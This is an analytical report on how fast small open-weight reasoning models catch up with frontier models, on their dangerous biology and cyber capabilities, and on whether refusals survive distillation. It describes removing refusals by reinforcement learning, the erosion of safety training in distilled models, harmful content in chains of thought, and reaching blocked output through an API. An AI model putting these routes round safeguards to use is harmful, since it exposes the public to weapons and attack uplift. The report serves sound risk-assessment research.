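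Raschka made a similar count on 3 December 2026, using an Artificial Analysis index designed to keep scores comparable over time. For each major open release, he looked up when a publicly available proprietary model had first reached the same score.

| Open model | Lag in days when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
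| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was still the best open model on 3 December. It had matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 when its weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after that model's release. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag is shortest on the day an open model is released, then grows by a day each day until a better one comes out. Averages over a period, such as Epoch AI's, include this waiting time.

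These numbers don't measure what a small model can do. Amazon Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which take 550 GB at 4 bits each. That is more than seventeen 32 GB graphics cards can hold, not counting the extra memory the model needs to generate text. A company or a university can rent such hardware, but most people with a home computer can't run the model. Small models also store fewer facts, so there is no reason to expect them to match the large ones on every test.

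*The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of what it costs to run benchmarks, found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Competition, better hardware and more efficient algorithms all contributed. Falling prices don't show how quickly small models caught up, because a model can be cheap to rent and still be far too large for a home computer, as R1 is.

Large open models affect the lag of small ones because small models can be trained on their outputs. DeepSeek released R1 on the same day as the small models trained on its outputs, so in competition mathematics their lag was no longer than R1's. Where this training works well, a small model's lag is roughly the large open model's lag plus the time needed to generate examples and train on them, which can be weeks. It worked less well on GPQA Diamond, where R1 scored 71.5 in January 2025 and no small model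 did better until July.

### Did reasoning spread faster than earlier abilities?

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is the natural comparison because it was the last large advance in ability before reasoning models. The figures below show how many days open models took to reach three OpenAI scores on the Epoch AI index.

| Earlier model | First open model of any size | Days | First small open model | Days |
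|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Llama 3.1 405B | 497 | Phi-4 (14 billion) | 639 |
| o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 | gpt-oss-20b | 327 |
| o1 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 232 | Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 495 |

By this measure, open models in general reached o1-preview's score nearly four times as fast as they reached GPT-4's, and small open models did so about twice as fast. But the scores are imprecise. OpenAI's June 2023 revision of GPT-4 scored 4 points lower than the March version, and Google's Gemma 2 27B passed that lower score in June 2024, almost six months before Phi-4. Small models also took nearly as long to reach o1's score as they may have taken to reach GPT-4's, unless an untested model reached o1's score earlier.

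Raschka's count and the table are both right, although they seem to conflict. Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the frontier at release, closer than R1 was six months later. The frontier had risen by less than 3 points on Epoch AI's index between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024, so Llama 3.1 matched a sixteen-month-old model and a ten-week-old one on the same day. Open models were already close behind the frontier before reasoning models existed. In January 2025, they stayed close after a large rise in frontier scores for the first time.

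This step may have been quick to copy because developers could match o1-preview in mathematics by starting from existing models. Matching GPT-4 had required them to pretrain better models, which takes months and enormous amounts of computation. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-32B within a week of o1-preview, and NovaSky turned it into Sky-T1 with a short, cheap training run. The slower progress on broad indices supports this explanation, because those scores depend more on what a model learned in pretraining.

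### What makes the lag grow or shrink

The lag shrinks when small models improve faster than the frontier did over the same range of scores. If the frontier took twelve months to make a given improvement and small models take nine, the lag falls by three months. Epoch AI found that small models were gaining 125 rating points a year on LM Arena and the frontier 80, so the lag on that benchmark was falling in 2025.

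Extending such trends very far would be a mistake. In mid-2026, the AI company Doubleword's post *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) fitted a line to the lag of open models and found that the lag would reach zero on that date. The post presents the prediction as a joke and repeats the calculation with 18 different measures. On 3 December, Raschka counted a lag of 93 days.

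According to Epoch AI, the frontier gained about 6 points a year on the index before the first reasoning models and has gained 14 a year since. The best small models gained 8.2 points in the 252 days between gpt-oss-20b and Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, or about 12 a year. If that rate is typical, their lag is growing slowly, but two models with wide error margins are too little evidence to establish a trend.

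Slower progress at the frontier would let small models catch up. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that frontier developers said early that year they could not keep expanding reinforcement learning at the same rate for more than one or two years, because they would run out of computing capacity. This constraint had not slowed the frontier by June 2026, the end of the period Epoch AI used to estimate its rate of 14 points a year.

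Some of the catching up measured in the 2025 study came from better cards rather than better models, because moving from a 24 GB card to a 32 GB card raised the study's size limit from 28 to 40 billion parameters. But the same study cites an estimate that the outputs of reasoning models are getting five times longer each year, which leaves less memory for the model itself.

The supply of teacher models may matter more than either. If companies stopped releasing strong open models, developers of small ones would have fewer chains of thought to copy and would have to rely more on reinforcement learning, which is a poor way to start training a weak model. I also expect small models to take longer to catch up on tasks that require many steps of tool use, where practice is slower and more expensive than in mathematics.

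In its review of 2025, Epoch AI predicts from the study of home graphics cards that any capability that appears at the frontier will be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. That prediction goes further than the data, because one of the study's four lags is longer than a year and all four are averages over general tests. The lags support the prediction for exam-style mathematics and, less securely, for science questions, but they don't cover dangerous capabilities.

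## Do the gains carry over to biology, chemistry and cyber attacks?

Thinking longer makes small models better at breaking into practice computer systems, but a small model that beats a frontier model in mathematics may still be worse at these attacks. There is little evidence on small models in biology and chemistry. A larger open model scored close to OpenAI's o3 on written biology questions. But in the largest public laboratory trial, beginners who could use o3 and other frontier models did little better than beginners who had only the internet.

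### What the inference assumes

The worry about small reasoning models is that if one running on a home computer matches o1 in mathematics, and o1 could help someone make a weapon or attack a network, then the small model could too, and nobody could withdraw it. This reasoning holds only if mathematics scores predict how useful a model is for dangerous work.

Mathematics scores may be a fair guide to a frontier model's other abilities, because the developers improve mathematics, science and programming together. The makers of small models often did not train them this broadly. For instance, less than 3 per cent of the examples that DeepSeek used to train its student models covered science or logic. A high AIME score is therefore weaker evidence of such a model's other abilities than of o1's.

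Dangerous work in these fields also requires knowledge, skills and resources that a mathematics exam doesn't. An AIME problem states everything the solver needs apart from school mathematics. Someone working with a pathogen needs specialist knowledge, some of it unwritten, as well as materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. Dangerous chemistry has similar requirements. A cyber attack needs no laboratory, but the attacker has to know particular programs and their flaws, use many tools and keep going for hours while most attempts fail.

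A model can supply only some of this, so its own test score doesn't measure its uplift, which is the improvement in what a person can do with it. Measuring uplift takes an experiment with people.

### Written tests of hazardous knowledge

The most widely used test is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. According to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), it has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry. The questions cover knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need, so that researchers can publish them without revealing the dangerous information itself.

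The Virology Capabilities Test is closer to laboratory practice because test-takers must work out what to do about experiments that have gone wrong, often with the help of a picture. Its developers reported in 2025 that expert virologists averaged about 22 per cent on questions from their own specialities, while o3 scored about 44 per cent. Many small reasoning models, including s1, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's distilled models, accept only text, so they can't be given the questions with pictures.

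Frontier models set a high standard for a small model to match. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that frontier models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. People with biology PhDs average 40 to 50 per cent on the institute's private biology questions, and in 2024 AISI first tested a model that scored higher.

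To isolate the effect of reasoning, we need the same model's scores with and without long thinking. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports such pairs for general tests. The lab evaluated 18 models, seven of them with 32 billion parameters or fewer. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can run with thinking on or off. The table also includes QwQ-32B, which Alibaba built on the Qwen2.5 series. SecEval has over 2,000 multiple-choice questions on computer security. All scores are percentages.

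| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | SecEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 20.0 | 44.9 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 56.7 | 57.6 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 33.3 | 53.5 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 76.7 | 68.2 | 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 23.3 | 49.5 | 71.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 70.0 | 54.0 | 66.8 |

Thinking raised scores by 37 to 47 points in mathematics and by 5 to 15 points on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. It brought no notable gain on the security quiz, where two of the three scores fell. As with R1, long thinking did little for factual recall.

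WMDP has a similar format to the security quiz, so long thinking probably adds little there. Long thinking should help more on troubleshooting questions, where the model has to work back from a symptom to a cause. Both are guesses based on similar tests. The GPQA figures are also uncertain, because the lab lists DeepSeek's updated R1 of May 2025 at 69.7, while a US government evaluation measured 81.3.

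Shanghai AI Lab also tested models on hazardous biology and chemistry. It could not rule out that most of them had passed its early-warning level, the "yellow line", but said a firmer claim would need a more detailed analysis of the threat. None had passed its "red line", the level it considers intolerable.

*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* covers a wider set of models and reports that reasoning models score far higher in capability than others. Reasoning models also tend to be newer, so comparing different models doesn't show how much of the gain comes from reasoning.

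None of these tests measures how well a person could use the model's answers in a lab. Experts write the questions in technical language, and a beginner wouldn't know how to ask them. A beginner is also less likely than an expert to spot a wrong answer and ask a better follow-up question, and may spend a week acting on the mistake. Written tests also can't measure whether someone can keep a cell culture free of contamination.

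### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus frontier models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block some biology questions.

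The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks were learning to measure tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus of the kind used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. Nobody gave the participants instructions or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

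The main measure was how many people completed the three middle tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Because so few succeeded, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the two success rates is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, far higher than the rates they saw. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so a null result can't show that AI made no difference.

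The partial results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The team divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, the team estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result.

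The models often failed at problems where one might expect reasoning to help. In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right fragments and reagents, and the models frequently suggested wrong ones. The AI group requested its first materials sooner than the internet group but asked for the correct ones about equally often. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows the hand movements. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

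Nobody in the trial used a small open model. Small models of mid-2025 still trailed the frontier on science questions, so they probably wouldn't have helped beginners more than o3 did. This conclusion applies only to that period, because both frontier and small models have since improved and people are getting better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who could judge the answers. But it was easier than a real project in some ways, since participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks.

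### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

An attacker who downloads a model can also train it further to make it more useful for an attack. Before releasing its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one, which has about 120 billion parameters. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the study.

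They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, a seven-figure dollar budget for computing and specialist data, but could not build such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning to remove the model's refusals, then trained one version further on biology with a web browser and another on computer security with a terminal. For comparison, they tested three large open models (DeepSeek's updated R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and a version of o3 that did not refuse biology questions.

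OpenAI calls a model's biological capability High if the model could give beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It had judged o3 below that level. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and lost on the other three. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. It answered long written questions well but did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

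OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the results and concluded that the model had not reached the High level in either biology and chemistry or cyber. The conclusion is less well supported for chemistry, because all eight tests in the study are about biology.

These results partly support the transfer argument. With extra training and a browser, an open model that OpenAI described as close to its o4-mini in mathematics also came close to a slightly older frontier model on written biology questions. But the model is three times this report's size limit for small models. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the smaller gpt-oss-20b, so its worst-case capability in biology is unknown.

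Wallace and colleagues also found that majority voting, which had helped small models so much on AIME, did not raise gpt-oss's score on multiple-choice biology questions. This is probably because most of the errors, like VibeThinker-3B's on GPQA Diamond, came from missing knowledge rather than slips.

OpenAI was testing its own product before a planned release, so an outside replication would be more convincing. It gave the rival open models no extra training, so the comparison probably understates what they could do and overstates how much gpt-oss added. This bias weakens OpenAI's case for release, which makes the comparison more believable.

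Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this comparison. If every developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than those already available, a series of small steps could take open models to a dangerous level without anyone objecting to any one release. They expect that even small open models may reach High capability if progress continues at a similar pace.

### Can reasoning make up for missing knowledge?

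If a model needs knowledge from its pretraining data to help with dangerous biology, a developer could leave that material out. This would work for a reasoning model only if it couldn't deduce the missing information.

OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and cut several other biology data sets roughly in half. It had not halved the biology data for o4-mini. The two models score about the same on AIME and GPQA, so if the missing data mattered, gpt-oss should have done worse on biology tests. Wallace and colleagues trained both models in the same way not to refuse requests, and found that gpt-oss did no worse on those tests.

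Halving a collection of texts removes few facts completely, which is a simpler explanation than reasoning filling the gap. If a fact appears in five documents and each has an even chance of being dropped, the fact disappears only when all five are dropped, which happens 1/2⁵ or about 3 per cent of the time. Most facts remain in the texts but appear less often. Only facts that appear in a single document disappear half of the time, and a test would need many questions about such facts to detect the loss.

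Thorough filtering, by contrast, left models knowing little about biological threats in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to the subject before pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did as well on unrelated tests as models trained on unfiltered data, and they learned little of the missing knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. But they could still use such information when someone put it in the prompt, as a search tool would.

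These were not reasoning models, so the experiment doesn't test whether a long chain of thought can reconstruct what the filter removed. In principle, a model could work out anything that follows from general science, but not the result of an experiment that was missing from its training data. Most practical laboratory knowledge consists of such results. Wallace and colleagues likewise think that many harmful capabilities depend more on combining knowledge than on reasoning, and that adding the filtered documents back might raise gpt-oss's scores further.

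Reasoning creates a new difficulty for unlearning, which means trying to remove knowledge from a finished model. The model may keep the material out of its answer but write it in its chain of thought. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) describes a method that suppresses hazardous biology in both places while training on mathematics solutions to preserve the model's ability to reason.

A small model is more likely to get around a filter by searching the web than by thinking longer, provided it has enough background knowledge to use what it finds.

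### Why cyber attacks are different

Skill in programming should transfer to cyber attacks more directly than skill in mathematics transfers to biology. Cyber attacks involve working with code, and small reasoning models have practised on hundreds of thousands of coding problems. Everything happens on a computer, so the model can carry out its own plan and read the error messages when a step fails. Because success is easy to check automatically, developers can also use reinforcement learning to train models on these tasks.

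Most cyber attack tests use capture-the-flag challenges. The tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system, and the model has to retrieve it. Cybench is a set of 40 such challenges from professional competitions. Shanghai AI Lab gave each model one run at every challenge, with at most three submissions and 30 messages.

Thinking helped in all three comparisons of small models. Qwen3-8B solved none of the 40 challenges with thinking off and two with it on. Qwen3-32B went from two to seven. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved one, while the reasoning model QwQ-32B solved four. Thinking had added nothing on the security quiz, so the gain came from using what the models already knew.

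The numbers are small, and any one of these gains could be luck. Even for Qwen3-32B, only five results changed if the seven solved challenges include the original two. Five changes would all go the same way by chance about once in sixteen times. Luck is a weaker explanation for all three pairs moving in the same direction.

Size alone explained little of the difference in how many challenges the models solved. Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters but no training in long reasoning, solved one, while a reasoning model less than a tenth of its size solved seven. Size or newer training did seem to matter among reasoning models, since DeepSeek's updated R1 solved ten.

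Qwen3-32B still did much worse on Cybench than its mathematics score would suggest. It scored 76.7 on AIME 2024, nearly four times GPT-4o's 20.0, but both models solved seven Cybench challenges. The tested version of GPT-4o dates from November 2024 and Qwen3-32B from April 2025, which suggests a lag of about five months for a small model. This estimate is very rough because the lab tested no earlier proprietary model that might have reached seven, and a score based on 40 challenges has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

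Most of the challenges that the models solved were easy, meaning that the fastest human team in the original competition had solved them within 11 minutes. Of 90 successful solutions across all the models, 83 came on the first submission. When the first submission was wrong, the models rarely found their mistake, even the models that often check their work in mathematics.

The US government measured 35.5 per cent for the updated R1 on Cybench, compared with 25.0 per cent in Shanghai, so the limit of 30 messages probably held some of the models back. The models tested in Shanghai also had unrestricted internet access, and published solutions to old challenges could have inflated their scores, though this would have happened with thinking on or off.

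OpenAI's worst-case study trained a cyber version of gpt-oss on 264 challenges and blocked websites with solutions. The model improved only slightly on professional challenges, by less than the margin of error, and still scored below o3. Without hints, none of the models, including o3, completed any of five longer exercises on a simulated network.

Most failures had little to do with computer security. The model waited too long for slow commands, misused its tools or gave up on a good approach too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. An attacker who searches a copy of the software for flaws can make that many attempts, but on someone else's live network, hundreds of failed attempts would probably attract attention.

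### How far large open models trail in cyber

The most careful evaluations of open models' cyber abilities come from two government bodies, AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. They mostly test models far too large for a home computer, but the results are still relevant to small ones because they show whether open models that match frontier models in mathematics also match them in cyber when size is not the obstacle.

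In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Two months later, CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored 93.1 on problems from a Stanford mathematics contest, just above GPT-5's 91.8. On the cyber benchmark Cybench, it scored 40.0 and GPT-5 scored 73.5.

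This contrast is partly an artefact of easy mathematics tests, because scores near 100 leave little room for a gap. Comparing odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, partly corrects for this. On a harder test, a mock AIME called OTIS-AIME, GPT-5 scored 91.9 and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 84.3, so GPT-5's odds of solving a problem were 2.1 times as high. On Cybench, its odds were 4.2 times as high. The cyber gap is still larger when measured in odds, but by less than in raw percentages.

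A win for the open model in mathematics but not in cyber is a clearer sign, because a ceiling on the mathematics test can't produce that result. The table gives five pairs, with the open model's score first, in per cent. The first three use AIME 2024 and Cybench as tested in Shanghai. The other two use CAISI's results, with OTIS-AIME for mathematics and either Cybench (fourth row) or the harder CTF-Archive (fifth row) for cyber.

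| Open model | Closed model | Mathematics | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | GPT-4o | 76.7 and 20.0 | 17.5 and 17.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 76.7 and 30.0 | 17.5 and 20.0 |
| QwQ-32B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 70.0 and 60.0 | 10.0 and 22.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Claude Opus 4 | 84.3 and 66.7 | 40.0 and 46.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97 and 92 | 32 and 46 |

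Some of these differences are within the margin of error, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's 32 per cent from a subset of the challenges. But the model that leads in mathematics does not lead in cyber in any of the five pairs. Four of the closed models come from Anthropic, whose models may be unusually good at using tools relative to their mathematical ability, so other pairs could look different.

A model that gets better at mathematics often gets better at cyber attacks too. Between January and May 2025, DeepSeek's R1 rose from 58.3 to 73.3 on the mathematics benchmark OTIS-AIME and from 16.7 to 35.5 on the cyber attack benchmark Cybench. But two models that score equally in mathematics won't necessarily score equally in cyber attacks.

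In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that two large open models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. On 70 short cyber tasks, from beginner to expert level, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

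AISI also used a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, and stalled around step 11. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not itself at the cyber frontier. The lag was longer on this long task, as we would expect if persistence is a separate weakness. But AISI treats the result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and it can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

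CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) independently places the model's cyber ability at the level of Opus 4.6, which agrees with the shorter of AISI's two figures. The frontier had since moved well past that level. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3 per cent of CTF-Archive and GPT-5.5 solved 70.5 per cent, although both scored above 97 per cent on two of the three mathematics tests.

AISI cautions that the shorter lag doesn't predict whether open models will soon repeat the large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released that July, gave an early indication. In a preliminary joint evaluation, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it averaged 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. On 41 real browser flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control over what the program runs, while the American models did so on about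 20.

However, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. It can therefore take over a small, poorly defended network by itself if someone gives it initial access. The simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers made sure the attack could be completed, so this success doesn't establish that the model could attack a well-protected company.

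These lags are all for large models, the only ones AISI tested. The lag of roughly five months for Qwen3-32B comes from short challenges, not from an attack on a whole network. Biology has no comparable figure, even for large open models. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, but it measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results, so its 4 to 7 months can't be used to estimate how long biological or chemical capabilities would take to spread.

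## Do a model's refusals survive when it learns to reason?

A model that could help with a dangerous request may still refuse. Developers train refusal separately from ability, and later training in reasoning can unintentionally weaken it. In one test, DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter distilled model refused 7 per cent of requests for help making illegal chemicals, while the Llama model it was built from refused 50 per cent. In a Chinese test on discrimination and social values, the same distilled model refused slightly more often than the Llama model. The effect therefore depends on the subject and probably on what the training examples contained.

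### How reasoning examples can displace refusals

Tests of refusal usually check only whether a model tries to answer, unlike tests of ability, which check whether the answer is right. A model that writes out a useless recipe therefore does badly on a refusal test.

A pretrained model continues almost any text, harmful or not. To make it refuse, the developer fine-tunes it on examples of refusals or rewards it for refusing. Both methods adjust the same parameters the model uses for everything else, so later training on another subject can partly undo the refusals. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that even fine-tuning chat models on harmless instructions made them comply with harmful requests more often.

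DeepSeek's training examples included few requests that called for a refusal. About 78 per cent were correct solutions to problems in mathematics, programming, science or logic, so none of those were refusals. The rest may include refusals, but DeepSeek does not say how many. In one published example from the rest, a response to a request for a poem, the chain of thought begins "Okay, I need to help the user". A student model trained on enough such openings learns to start work on whatever it is asked.

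The students also missed their teacher's safety training, because their reasoning examples came from a version of R1 that had not yet been through the last round of reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek rewarded R1 in that round using scores from a separate model, which it had trained on 106,000 labelled examples to recognise unsafe responses.

Distillation can also make a student model refuse more, because the content of the training examples matters more than distillation itself. In *Self and Cross-Model Distillation for LLMs* (2024), three open models refused harmful requests more often after training on a small number of answers from Claude 3 Opus, which refused about 95 per cent of those requests.

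### The students before and after

Of DeepSeek's six student models, only the 70B had refusal training before DeepSeek trained it to reason. It started from a chat model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, while the other five started from models that had only been pretrained. Published comparisons use chat models that Alibaba or Meta made from the same or a similar base as the "before" models for those five. A lower score for one of the five therefore means that DeepSeek's training instilled fewer refusals than Alibaba's or Meta's did, not that the student lost refusals it already had.

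Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-use Dilemma in LLMs*, built LibraChemQA, a chemistry test with questions on how to make 633 legal compounds and 633 illegal ones. The illegal compounds include chemical weapons and controlled medicines, and the question for each compound is worded five ways. A response counts as blocked if it contains a warning word such as "illegal" or "toxic", or if a GPT model finds no synthesis method or chemical equation in it. The safety score is the share of requests for illegal compounds that are blocked.

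The 70B Llama student's safety score was 7.2 per cent, compared with 49.7 for its parent. The 7B Qwen student scored 8.2, compared with 23.2 for Qwen2.5-7B, which is not its parent. Both students answered over 99 per cent of the legal requests, but so did Qwen2.5-7B, and the Llama parent answered 98 per cent. Distillation therefore removed many of the Llama model's refusals and made it hardly any more useful on this test.

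The test doesn't check whether a synthesis method would work, so it measures the model's willingness to answer rather than how dangerous the answers are. Only about six of the 70B student's 3,165 responses to legal requests counted as blocked, which is surprisingly few because chemistry answers often warn that something is toxic. The program may have applied the word rule less strictly than the paper describes. This is unlikely to explain a 42-point drop, since the same program marked the parent's responses.

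In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) at the telecoms company China Unicom tested all six students in Chinese. Their benchmark has two parts. In the first, the model identifies risky content in multiple-choice questions. In the second, it gets risky questions about discrimination and violations of social values, and the team measured how often it refused, how often it replied responsibly and how often its reply was harmful. The percentages in the second part correspond to 463 questions.

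The table shows percentage scores for the two student models that were run on both tests. Each cell gives the comparison model's score first, then the student's.

| Student | Illegal chemistry requests blocked | Risky Chinese questions refused | Harmful replies in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 49.7, 7.2 | 52.5, 55.1 | 6.9, 3.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 23.2, 8.2 | 64.2, 60.5 | 7.1, 3.0 |

Averaged over all six students, refusals in Chinese fell only from 60.7 to 59.4 per cent, and harmful replies fell from 5.6 to 3.1. Responsible replies fell further, from 55.6 to 50.7. Many replies were neither refusals nor harmful, but the chemistry test counts every illegal request that isn't blocked as a failure.

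The Llama 70B student's results also vary by subject within the Chinese test. It refused 81 per cent of the questions about social values, up from 72, but only 20 per cent of those about discrimination, down from 26. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Llama models had seen little Chinese in pretraining and learned from DeepSeek's examples to understand the questions better. Better understanding could explain the rise but not the fall. DeepSeek's general examples may have included refusals on some subjects and few on others, but the company hasn't published them, so nobody outside it can check.

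An average can hide such changes completely. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) asked small models questions about social bias and let them decline to answer. Distillation barely changed how often the models declined, but the distilled models gave far more stereotyped answers to questions that the originals had declined. Ordinary fine-tuning had the same effect, but weaker.

### The teacher's own refusals

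R1 also complied with more harmful requests than V3, which shares its base model. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested both models on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and used Llama Guard, a model trained to detect unsafe text, to judge the responses. Llama Guard flagged 30.0 per cent of R1's responses as harmful and 18.0 per cent of V3's. It flagged fewer from two small chat models, 13.5 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.5 per cent for Google's Gemma 2 9B.

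Half of the gap between R1 and V3 comes from requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs. R1 gave harmful responses to 13 of these 28 requests (46.4 per cent), and V3 to 1 (3.6 per cent). The two models did equally well on harassment. Twenty-eight requests is a small sample, but the result agrees with the chemistry test, in which R1 itself blocked only 6.3 per cent of illegal requests.

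Some of the harmful material appears only in the chain of thought. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which R1's answer to a chemistry request ended with a warning, after its reasoning had already set out a synthesis route. DeepSeek's own HarmBench results show how much this can matter. Without any outside filter, 35.0 per cent of R1's responses counted as safe when the judge saw the reasoning, and 58.0 per cent when it saw only the answer. V3 scored 67.0. (DeepSeek's version includes requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics, which R1 often supplied, so these scores aren't comparable with the 30.0 per cent above.)

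A distilled model may copy the appearance of careful deliberation without its function. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that for some requests, the first sentence of reasoning largely determined whether DeepSeek's distilled 8B Llama model refused. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the decision developed gradually over the course of the reasoning. The paper suggests distillation as one possible cause of this difference, but the two models also differ in many other ways, including who trained them. If distillation is a cause, safety findings from distilled models may not apply to other reasoning models.

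### The filter on DeepSeek's servers

DeepSeek also wrote its own test of 1,120 questions, with 20 in Chinese and 20 in English on each of 28 subjects, from discrimination to cybercrime and professional ethics. GPT-4o sorted the responses into unsafe answers, safe answers and refusals, and its labels matched those of human judges on over 95 per cent of a sample. These are the results in per cent.

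| Model | Unsafe answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2 | 5.6 |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5 | 27.3 |
| V3 alone | 17.6 | 8.1 |
| V3 with DeepSeek's filter | 5.3 | 25.4 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 17.1 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 50.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 3.6 |

The filter first compares each user's question with a list of sensitive keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question and R1's response to V3 with a set of safety rules, and V3 checks whether the response breaks any of them. The service can then withdraw the response. The filter removed about two thirds of R1's unsafe answers, but safe answers also fell from 69 to 64 per cent, so it blocked roughly one safe answer for every three unsafe ones. The filter made a larger difference when testers tried to trick the model.

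This filter is separate software that runs on DeepSeek's servers. The download contains only R1's weights, so anyone who runs the model at home gets the version that scored 25.2 per cent. The students also come without the filter, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives no safety scores for them. DeepSeek published the instructions it gives to V3 and advises companies that offer R1 to the public to build a similar filter, but someone who wants harmful answers has no reason to add one.

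Even DeepSeek's own services may not have been equally protected. When Zhang and colleagues tried R1 in early 2025, the website blocked sensitive output, but they still got it through the developer API.

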